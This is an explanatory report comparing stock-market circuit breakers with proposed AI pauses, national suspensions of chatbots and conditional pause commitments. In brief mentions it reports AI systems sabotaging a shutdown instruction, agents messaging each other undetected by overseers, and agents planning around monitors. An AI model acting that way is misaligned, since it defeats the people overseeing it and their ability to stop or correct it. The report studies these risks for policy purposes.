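Market-wide trading halts start automatically, without an official deciding when. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and their industry advisers prepared at the SEC's request, describes the process. A shared data service calculates the three trigger levels each morning and receives a new index value every second. When the index crosses a level, the service alerts its subscribers, and each share's listing exchange sends out a halt message for it. After 15 minutes the listing exchange begins an auction to reopen the share, and the other exchanges wait for the auction to finish before trading that share again.

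Options exchanges' rules require them to halt whenever the stock exchanges do, as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) explains. FINRA, which oversees brokers, has adopted the same rule as the exchanges, so dealers can't trade shares among themselves during a halt. The futures market is less tightly connected because CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the S&P 500, doesn't receive the automatic messages. Its staff listen to a conference call and stop trading by hand. In March 2020 they were about a minute late each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

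A separate rule, described in the SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, covers sudden moves in a single share. It blocks trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5%, 10% or 20% on either side, depending on the share. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

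### From the 1987 crash to the present rule

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady reported the following January that the markets had in effect halted anyway, in a disorderly way, as they reached the limits of their liquidity. Brady's report recommended planning halts in advance instead of relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure." The exchanges adopted their first rule that year and have changed it several times since:

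| Rule in force from | Falls that stopped trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points in the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | 1 and 2 hours |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points in the Dow | 30 and 60 minutes |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow | Up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours, rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

The early triggers were set in points, so they became smaller percentages as the market rose. They first stopped trading on 27 October 1997, when the Dow fell 350 points, or only 4.54%. The market reopened after half an hour, fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and closed for the day, down 7.2%. SEC staff concluded that the triggers were much too low. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign in 1997 that buyers had disappeared. The second trigger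 was also close to the first and would end trading for the day, which may have encouraged investors to sell as soon as the market reopened.

The higher triggers set in 1998 had the opposite problem, because they did not halt trading during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 pm and then rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded at one penny. The fall never reached the 10% trigger, and the rule allowed no 10% halt after 2:30 pm in any case. The exchanges then lowered the triggers, shortened the halts and allowed them until 3:25 pm. They also introduced pauses for single shares, which they later replaced with the price bands.

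### Four halts in March 2020

The 2012 rule first stopped trading in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The index crossed the 7% level on four days within a week and a half:

| Date | Time of halt | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

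On 9 and 12 March, prices recovered a little after the halt and then fell again. On 16 March, prices were lower when trading resumed and recovered during the day, but the index fell in the last 35 minutes, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. On 18 March, the index kept falling after the halt and then rallied before the close.

The system succeeded in stopping everyone. More than 9,000 shares and other securities halted promptly, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. It is less clear whether the halts calmed investors. The Working Group concluded that they did so without causing harm, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. But one passage of its report puts volatility after the halts at about the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks, while another puts it at the much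 lower level of January. According to DerivSource, the World Federation of Exchanges also found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased.

Both groups represent exchanges, which run the system and have reason to defend it. Volatility that falls after a halt might also have fallen anyway, since markets are often most volatile just after opening. The economist Hui Chen, interviewed by MIT Sloan, asked whether it was necessary to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock." A halt gives frightened investors time to think and buyers time to arrive, but it could not reduce the pandemic's harm to business.

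### Four trading days in China

China introduced its own market-wide rule on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The index reached both levels that afternoon. On 7 January it reached both again within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

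*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation. The design probably made this worse, because after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points would stop investors from trading until the next day. The American rule leaves 13 points between the first halt and a full closure. China's triggers were close to the levels at which New York halted and then closed trading in 1997. American exchanges abandoned those levels the following year.

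Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling yuan and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Chinese shares rose about 2% the day after the circuit-breaker rule was suspended but fell about 5% the next trading day, so removing the rule did not end the selling.

### The magnet effect

Economists call the rush to sell before a halt the *magnet effect*. Suppose an investor must raise cash by this evening and will pay a $20,000 penalty if the market closes before she sells. Selling immediately into a falling market costs her $5,000 more than waiting. She should sell immediately if she thinks the chance of an early closure is above 25%. Her sale then pushes the index closer to the trigger, which gives the next investor more reason to hurry. A 15-minute halt would cost her little, so the prospect of one gives her much less reason to rush.

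*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market that has a circuit breaker and compares it with an identical one that doesn't. Investors disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow to buy more of them. Optimists could not sell shares to limit their losses during a halt, so borrowing becomes too risky and they cut their debts before a halt starts. The price then depends more on what pessimists will pay. As the market nears the trigger, volatility rises sharply and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. The economists report that market data support these predictions.

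According to an earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the effect of circuit breakers on welfare depends on why people trade. A halt does more harm when investors are mostly trading to share risk, and it can help when they are mostly speculating irrationally.

*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports a related result for individual shares nearing their own price ceilings. By one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices became six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt, but the finding comes from a small group of shares.

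The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March without going on to 7%, and it fell 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. On the other three days when trading halted, the index fell well past 7% after trading resumed, which suggests that the trigger was not pulling it down. This is weak evidence against the effect, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when investors had little time to react to an approaching trigger. The Working Group also had no data on the 20% level, where investors in the model have the strongest reason to rush.

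Triggering the halt by volatility instead of price might reduce the problem. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a volatility-based halt has weaker side effects.

### Proposals for AI circuit breakers

The closest copy of the market rule is in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by five researchers at Google DeepMind. They imagine a network in which large numbers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) trade services with one another. Automatic monitors would watch for warning signs such as a jump in the number of transactions, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response could start with higher fees or speed limits for particular agents and escalate to a pause in all non-essential activity. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks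 and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, also suggest tiered circuit breakers and compare them to those in stock markets.

*Coordinated Pausing* applies a similar idea to research. A developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, and other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too. The paper considers several versions, from a voluntary scheme to a legal duty. They cover pauses in research and development more than shutdowns of products already in use.

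US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the Department of Homeland Security could order such a company to limit, suspend or shut down its system if, for example, the system sabotaged a shutdown instruction or its unintended behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the commerce secretary, who would act on warnings from independent experts. Neither bill had received a committee vote by August, according to Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act* (2026).

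| | US stock markets | Tomašev and colleagues | *Coordinated Pausing* | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fall in the S&P 500 | Unusual activity among agents | Model fails a set of tests | Official finds that a serious incident has occurred |
| Authority | Automatic rule | Automatic monitors | Developers, an auditor or the law | Homeland Security secretary |
| Scope | All stock and options exchanges | Some agents, or all non-essential ones | Related work at every participating developer | Company running the system |
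| Restart | Auctions after 15 minutes, or the next day | After analysis and any necessary containment | After developers put safeguards in place | Terms would depend on the order |

An order under the Kill Switch Act would let the company's rivals keep running their models, as the order against Claude Fable 5 did. It would settle who can stop a dangerous model but would not remove the competitive penalty for stopping, unless officials issued the same order to every developer. Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026 includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A wait that applied to every developer would delay them all without needing an incident to trigger it, but models already on sale would keep running.

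### AI has no S&P 500

Everyone in the stock market sees the same index, and it hardly matters who reports a price. No comparable number exists for the danger of AI systems. The developer usually has the best evidence, but it may not notice a problem or may not disclose it. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI revealed in summer 2026 that its agents had been messaging each other undetected for months.

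A joint halt would remove one reason for developers to hide failures. A developer that reports a failure and stops alone loses ground to its rivals, which would not happen if its report stopped the whole industry. But a developer could also abuse this rule by reporting an alarming test result to try to delay a rival's launch.

Needless halts could also be frequent. Suppose six developers each have a 5% chance a year of reporting a failure that turns out to be harmless. If any report stops everyone, the chance of at least one needless halt in a year is about 26%. By comparison, the S&P 500 fell 7% or more during the day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. The Working Group preferred a broad index to the price of a single traded product, because a temporary imbalance of orders can distort one price. For AI, this suggests requiring several independent tests to show a failure before everyone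 has to stop, although that would delay the response to a real emergency.

Publishing an exact trigger may create a magnet effect too. A developer that expected a long halt could release a model early or hurry through the last days of a training run, and customers could download an open-weight model while it was still available. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the details of monitoring from the agents so the agents can't plan around it. But rival developers need to know at least roughly what will trigger a halt, or they can't be confident that the rule will stop everyone else.

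### Which systems to stop, and for how long

A crash affects the whole market, so it makes sense to close every exchange, but an AI fault may affect only one model. If regulators stopped every developer because one model was deleting files, they would protect that model's developer from losing customers but harm everyone who relied on the models without the fault. A trading pause for a single share is a better guide to this case. It stops trading in that share on every exchange, just as an order could stop one model on every cloud service that offers it. But that model's developer would then be the only one at a competitive disadvantage.

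A wider halt is easier to justify when systems share a weakness. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues that when many agents use the same underlying model and interact, the main concern is the risk they create together. It treats circuit breakers as a control problem in which the controller sees only part of what is happening. This description fits the first days of an AI incident, when it may be unclear whether other developers' models have the same flaw. Even a halt that covered every American developer would leave foreign systems running, and some customers would switch to them.

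The AI halts of 2026 lasted much longer than a 15-minute trading halt. Claude Fable 5 was off for about 18 days, and OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. At the revenue Cloutier and colleagues report, a complete shutdown would cost Anthropic about $1.9 million in 15 minutes and $3.75 billion in three weeks. If its rivals stopped too, Anthropic would not lose customers to them, but it would still lose three weeks of income. Hospitals, banks and other users would also lose the service, and during a general halt they could not buy a substitute. An exemption for essential uses would help them, but it would give every developer a reason to call its customers essential.

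A long halt also needs practice. The stock market's data services test their system four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two tests. Stephen Casper, who studies AI governance at Harvard, told Mother Jones that he knew of no public evidence of AI companies "doing anything equivalent to a fire drill." Governments are not much better prepared. LawAI, a think tank, criticised the US government for using powers designed for other purposes to improvise its response to a frontier AI system, the kind of disorder Brady's report warned about.

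Restarting an AI system is also harder than reopening a stock exchange. An exchange can reopen on schedule without knowing why prices fell, because the auction sets a new price, but an AI system with an unexplained fault is as dangerous after a 15-minute halt as it was before. If the halt ends automatically, the system may restart with the fault still there, and if it ends only when a regulator is satisfied, developers can't tell customers when service will resume. A compromise would be an automatic halt of a few days that the regulator could extend only by publishing its evidence. Developers would know the minimum length of the halt in advance, but a regulator that needed three weeks to investigate would have to argue for an extension before it knew what was wrong.

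## National suspensions: Italy's ChatGPT block and China's exam-week shutdowns

Stock exchanges halt trading under automatic rules, but the best-known national suspensions of AI services were human decisions. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an order against one provider, OpenAI, and Italians lost ChatGPT for four weeks. In June 2025, China's most popular chatbots stopped answering questions about exam papers during the university entrance exams. Because the Chinese companies stopped together and only during exam hours, none risked losing much to the others.

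### Italy's order against OpenAI

The authority, known as the Garante, acted soon after a data breach. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT exposed subscribers' chat histories and payment details for nine hours, according to *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025). The breach affected 440 users in Italy, and OpenAI did not notify the Garante. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for collecting the personal data it used to train its models.

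On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The order required OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, The Decoder (2023) reported.

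OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and six days later the authority set nine conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required OpenAI to meet seven of them by 30 April. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show it to users in Italy
- let people object to that use, whether or not they used ChatGPT
- let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction was impossible
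- base its training on users' data on consent or "legitimate interest," not on its contract with them
- ask users their age and turn away those who said they were under 18.

The other two conditions, a publicity campaign and a plan for verifying ages, had deadlines in May. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported. The Garante continued its investigation and later fined OpenAI €15 million.

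OpenAI could return quickly because it could meet the conditions with notices, forms and a new legal justification, without retraining anything. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the order applied to the ChatGPT service in Italy, although the disputed data had also shaped the model's parameters. OpenAI never said publicly whether it had removed that data. A regulator worried about a model's behaviour could not safely lift a suspension on similar terms, because the model would return with the same fault.

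The block probably did OpenAI little harm, because it covered only one country and few rivals were ready to take the company's Italian customers. It may have done more harm to Italians who used ChatGPT for work and competed with people abroad who still had it.

### What happened to Italian developers

Economists used Italy's ChatGPT block to measure how suddenly losing an AI tool affects people's work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with about 6,400 users in Austria and France. They reported that the Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

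That figure covers only the chance that a developer published a release, meaning a version of a program ready for others to install. On an average day, 2.4% of developers with a listed employer or other organisation did so, and the block lowered this by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, or about a dozen fewer releases a day among the Italians in the sample. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change for the same group, and developers with no listed organisation showed no effect on any measure. The fall in releases had disappeared by the next three working days.

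The economists thought developers had lost time looking for ways around the block. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first Monday and averaged 21 points above the expected level that week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9%. But these figures are national, so they don't show whether the developers in the study did the searching, or whether the searchers got back into ChatGPT.

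A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and found no significant change in overall output, though Italians resolved about a third fewer issues, GitHub's term for bug reports and tasks. Less experienced users became roughly 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code they struggled to recognise, or had distracted them. The rise in output is uncertain because it loses significance at the 5% level once they correct for the number of tests they ran, but the rise in accepted changes remains significant.

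A longer study found almost the opposite. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared Italian developers with those in France and Portugal over 16 weeks:

| Study | Users | Period compared | Overall output | Less experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | About 8,200 | 2 working days before and after | Releases down about 50%, other measures unchanged | Not split by the same measure |
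| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Over 36,000 | 4 working days before and after | No significant change | About 10% more likely to produce something at first |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Down 6.4% during the block | Down 15.2%, not fully recovered 4 weeks later |

The different time periods don't fully explain the disagreement. In Bonabi and colleagues' weekly figures, output fell by 7.9% in the first week, which Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied. It was close to normal in the second and third weeks and down 7.4% in the fourth, though that drop is only weakly significant. If developers were gradually adapting, output should not have dropped again. The fourth week included Italy's 25 April holiday, and the study adjusts for the number of working days but not for extra time people took off around the holiday. The two teams also define inexperience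 differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky count accounts opened since 2017, about half their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues count the newest quarter of accounts.

The teams also disagree about what else Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give launch dates showing that neither had officially reached Europe, which seems better supported. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, stayed available. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects in other languages. Bonabi and colleagues see no sign in this that programmers switched to Copilot, but switching would produce a smaller fall in the languages it supported, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

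Their check on VPNs is weaker. They looked only at the first week, assuming that few people would have set up a VPN by then, but Italian searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. If many developers got around the block, both teams have underestimated the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

The block also affected finance. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that financial analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* reports that, in an earlier version of the paper, the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI lagged by about 8.7% during the block. That gap is far too large to be explained by a month without a chatbot, so investors may have feared lasting restrictions, or something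 else may have hurt those firms.

This evidence is all about the tools of 2023. ChatGPT was then five months old, and developers mostly copied code in and out of a chat window. A firm that relied on AI agents as heavily as Anthropic did by 2026 would probably lose much more than 6% of its output if all of them stopped. If only one provider's agents stopped, the firm would have more substitutes than firms had in 2023.

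### China's exam-week shutdowns

About 13.4 million students took China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, between 7 and 10 June 2025. Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours. Students could have used the feature to get answers by photographing questions. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos on the third day but declined to answer questions about test papers, according to Asianet Newsable. NetEase relays a local newspaper report that DeepSeek had made similar changes.

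It is unclear who told the companies to do this. The chatbots' replies gave only exam fairness as the reason. Remarks by company staff the following May suggest they expected an official instruction. ByteDance's customer service said Doubao would block photo questions again but that it had not yet received a notice, and Baidu said it had received none either. An employee of iFlytek, another AI company, had no firm news but thought every large model would face limits. These remarks are consistent with a government order, but the companies could also have been waiting for their own managers to decide.

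Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reports that the restrictions also inconvenienced some university students, who were not taking the exam. When the companies prepared to repeat the restrictions in 2026, some people online asked why they were necessary, since exam halls already banned phones and used signal jammers. Many others thought they were unavoidable because cheating devices had become hard to detect.

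The 2026 plan was at least as broad. On 29 May, the state broadcaster CCTV said that the main AI platforms would block photo recognition and explanations during exam hours from 7 to 10 June but still answer everyday questions. Online homework tools for schoolchildren would also limit their answers, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). These reports appeared before the exam, so they show only that the companies planned to repeat the suspension. The evidence for 2025 is stronger because journalists tried the chatbots while the restrictions were in force.

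### Why it cost the Chinese companies so little

The main chatbots stopped at the same time, so a user who couldn't get an answer from Kimi had little reason to try Yuanbao. Foreign chatbots weren't an easy alternative either, since ChatGPT is not available in China. As in a trading halt, stopping put each company at almost no competitive disadvantage. A company that kept answering alone might even have been worse off, because it would have become known for helping students cheat in the country's most important exam.

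The suspension was also tiny. If photo questions make up a tenth of a chatbot's use and the exams take eight hours a day for four days, the company would suspend about 0.04% of a year's use, and people with an innocent question could ask it that evening. Anthropic lost roughly 15 times as large a share when Claude Fable 5 was suspended.

The exam timetable also set when the shutdown would start and end, so nobody had to judge whether a system had become safe. Users could plan around the dates, and no business had to look for another supplier. The shutdown did not suggest that anything was wrong with the product either.

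A halt to a dangerous frontier model would share few of these advantages. It could last for weeks, cover the functions that customers pay most for and have no fixed end. China's experience is good evidence that competing companies can switch off the same function on the same day, but it gives very little indication of whether they would do so if it cost them a tenth of their revenue.

### When a suspension moves the risk abroad

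A national suspension achieves less if people turn to foreign systems. The *leakage rate* is the amount of use that moves abroad divided by the amount suspended. If a country suspends 100 units of use and 40 move abroad, the leakage rate is 40% and the other 60 units stop.

Whether this makes people safer depends on the foreign systems. If they are twice as risky per unit of use, the 40 units carry as much risk as 80 did before, so total risk falls by a fifth. If they are three times as risky, total risk rises by a fifth. The break-even point is one divided by the leakage rate:

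| Leakage rate | Use that stops | Total risk rises if foreign systems are riskier by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 20% | 80% | 5 |
| 40% | 60% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.25 |

People who use a VPN to return to the suspended system complicate this calculation, because they are using the same system as before. If 20 of 100 units return that way and another 20 move to a foreign system three times as risky, the remaining risk is 20 plus 60, or 80% of the original.

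The calculation also assumes that harm grows in proportion to use, which is reasonable for faulty code or fraud but not for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. One determined user may be enough to cause that harm, and such a user is among the most likely to get around the suspension.

Nobody has measured Italy's leakage rate. The searches for VPNs show that many people wanted a way around the block, but not how much of their ChatGPT use they recovered. Switching during the Fable 5 suspension can't be used to estimate it either, because Anthropic kept selling its other models.

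Several things raise or lower leakage:

- **VPNs.** An individual can set one up in minutes. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, so business use probably leaks less than private use.
- **Open-weight models and local copies.** A company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it on its own machines, and the use never crosses a border. A government could order domestic cloud providers to stop hosting such models, but the largest ones need expensive hardware, so this would mainly stop smaller users. In China, a small model stored on a smuggled phone would have got past both the suspension and the signal jammers.
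- **Business contracts.** A bank can't send customer records to a new foreign supplier until its lawyers and security staff agree, which may take months. A bank that already has a second supplier abroad can switch the same day.
- **Payment controls.** A government could forbid banks and card companies to pay foreign AI providers. This would reduce heavy commercial use but do nothing about free services or downloaded models.

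Leakage also grows the longer a suspension lasts. If a developer needs three hours to move to a foreign system and then saves half an hour a day by using it, the move saves time overall only if the suspension lasts more than six working days. Hardly anyone would switch for a few exam sessions, but many would for a halt of several months.

### Who can order a wider suspension

Every data protection authority in the EU has the power Italy used against ChatGPT, and Italy's authority, the Garante, used it again in January 2025 against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. But the GDPR covers only the processing of personal data, so an authority could not easily use it against a model that had escaped its developer's control or helped someone attack a power grid, unless personal data was also involved. The authority would also have to issue a separate order to each provider.

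Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. National authorities can order similar steps for individual AI products that present a risk.

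For a large company, a fine of 3% of turnover is about 11 days of worldwide revenue. If a fifth of its sales were in Europe, the fine would equal about 55 days of European revenue, so the company might find it cheaper to pay than to accept a longer suspension, at least until the Commission took further action. The Act also has no procedure for stopping every provider at once. The Commission would have to make a case against each model, which would be difficult in the first days of an incident.

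The United States has no law written for suspending AI services. The export controls that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 restrict only foreigners' access, and the AI Kill Switch Act was still a bill in August 2026. The department can also ban technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, as it did in 2024 with software from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It could use that power to block Chinese AI services during an American suspension. This would reduce leakage, but Americans could still run Chinese open-weight models they had already downloaded.

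China's government has the broadest powers of the three. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend the services of a provider that breaks them, and its Cybersecurity Law lets the government temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public-security emergency. It may rarely need to use these powers against domestic companies, because in 2025 the main chatbots stopped without any published order.

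## Conditional and reciprocal promises to stop

China's chatbot companies followed the same exam timetable, so each could expect the others to stop during the same hours. Leading AI developers in different countries have no such timetable and no government with authority over all of them. They could make *conditional commitments*, promises to stop if a stated condition holds, usually that rivals stop too. A well-designed promise can remove a developer's fear of stopping alone, but it gives much less protection against a rival that promises to stop and secretly carries on.

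### From "I stop if you stop" to a treaty

Two firms can each promise "I stop if you stop" and keep their word while running their systems forever, because each is waiting for the other to stop. They also need a date or an event that makes them stop together. Anthropic acknowledged this when it raised the idea of a verified pause in June 2026, writing that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in Felstead).

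A threshold promise binds nobody until enough parties have joined. Economists call this an *assurance contract*, and crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

One side can also stop something first and invite the other to match it. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this for the Cold War in 1962, recommending small concessions that each side could make without serious harm. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each firm scores −10 if both run, −15 if it stops alone and 0 if both stop. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-three chance of persuading the rival to follow. A firm that stops only a tenth of its activity risks roughly a tenth as much. But the rival scores 5 if it keeps running alone, so it will follow only if it cares about later rounds.

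States can go further and sign a treaty that sets up inspections and penalties and requires each government to control its own companies. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, and states can withdraw from them.

### A contract between five labs

Suppose five labs face the payoffs of that prisoner's dilemma, and one lab that keeps running harms the others as much as a single rival did before. Someone offers them a contract that requires all five to stop on the same day but binds nobody until all five have signed.

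If the other four labs sign, a lab raises its payoff from −10 to 0 by signing too. If any of the four refuses, the contract never takes effect and signing doesn't change the lab's payoff. So a lab can't lose by signing. Refusing also wouldn't let it run while the others stop, because all five keep running if any one refuses.

Once the contract is in force, labs are again tempted to cheat, because a lab that secretly runs its system scores 5 instead of 0. To deter this, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed 5. If the other labs would catch half of all cheating, the penalty has to exceed 10, which in this example is the value of the lead the cheater hoped to gain. If they would catch only a tenth, it has to exceed 50, and a court or an industry body might never impose a penalty that large.

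Requiring every signature also gives each lab a veto. The table shows how likely the contract is to take effect if the labs decide independently:

| Chance that each lab signs | All five must sign | Four signatures are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 74% |
| 90% | 59% | 92% |
| 95% | 77% | 98% |

The lower threshold makes an agreement more likely, but every lab would again prefer to be the one that keeps running while the others stop. If four labs stop and the fifth runs, the four score −15 each, which is worse than if nobody had signed. A sixth lab that was never invited to sign, perhaps in another country, would leave the members just as badly off. To protect them, the contract could lapse if an outsider came within, say, three months of their best models, but then any fast-moving outsider could restart the race.

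### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but would consider itself free to resume if the United States and Britain continued. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so a halt would have required the Americans to give up much more than the Soviets. Both Western powers kept testing.

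That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and designed a detection network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. On 22 August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a permanent ban would open, if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union had resumed testing, and exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but he did not resume testing. None of the three countries then tested a bomb for nearly 34 months.

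They did this without a treaty or inspectors, and nobody ever built the Geneva network. Each side relied on its own seismometers and on aircraft that collected radioactive debris. These could reveal explosions in the atmosphere but might miss small ones underground. The promise was also vague about what counted as a test. American scientists secretly ran experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of explosive, and their government decided these were allowed.

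The moratorium weakened before it collapsed. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, promising only to give notice first. France, which had made no promise to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and did so two days later. It exploded more than 50 bombs by early November, including the largest ever built.

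The Soviet Union had obviously prepared to resume testing while still observing the moratorium. The United States responded with an underground test within weeks but did not begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962. President John F. Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations from a distance.

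An AI developer could prepare for a restart in the same way. During a pause in training, it could collect data, install chips and write the code for its next run, and so start well ahead of a rival that had paused in good faith. Still, the moratorium kept bitter enemies from testing for almost three years, much longer than any AI company has paused so far.

### Bush and Gorbachev in 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind intended for battlefields and ships, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later. By comparison, the two countries had spent about nine years negotiating START, the treaty on long-range weapons they had signed that July.

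| | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | Destroy nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles, take tactical weapons off ships, take bombers off alert | Broadly the same, plus destroy nuclear mines and suspend nuclear tests for a year |
| Done | Finished withdrawing the weapons by July 1992 and dismantled the last artillery shells in 2003 | Moved tactical warheads from the other republics to Russia by May 1992 and reported destroying most of those it had promised to |
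| Verified | No agreed inspections | No agreed inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of keeping some of the weapons |

Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads, so even incomplete cuts removed thousands of weapons. Nobody outside Russia can say exactly how many, because there were no inspections.

Bush gave up unusually little with his first step. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so short-range weapons in Europe had few remaining targets. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials were also more worried about Soviet warheads going missing than about Soviet generals using them. Removing the weapons made sense for the United States even if Gorbachev did nothing. The case is good evidence that a rival will sometimes match a step that both sides already want. It gives less reason to expect a match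 when a company would have to give up the product that earns most of its money.

### The 2026 proposals

The petition by AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, urged Washington to back an international framework that could later slow AI development, but its signatories made no promises themselves. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

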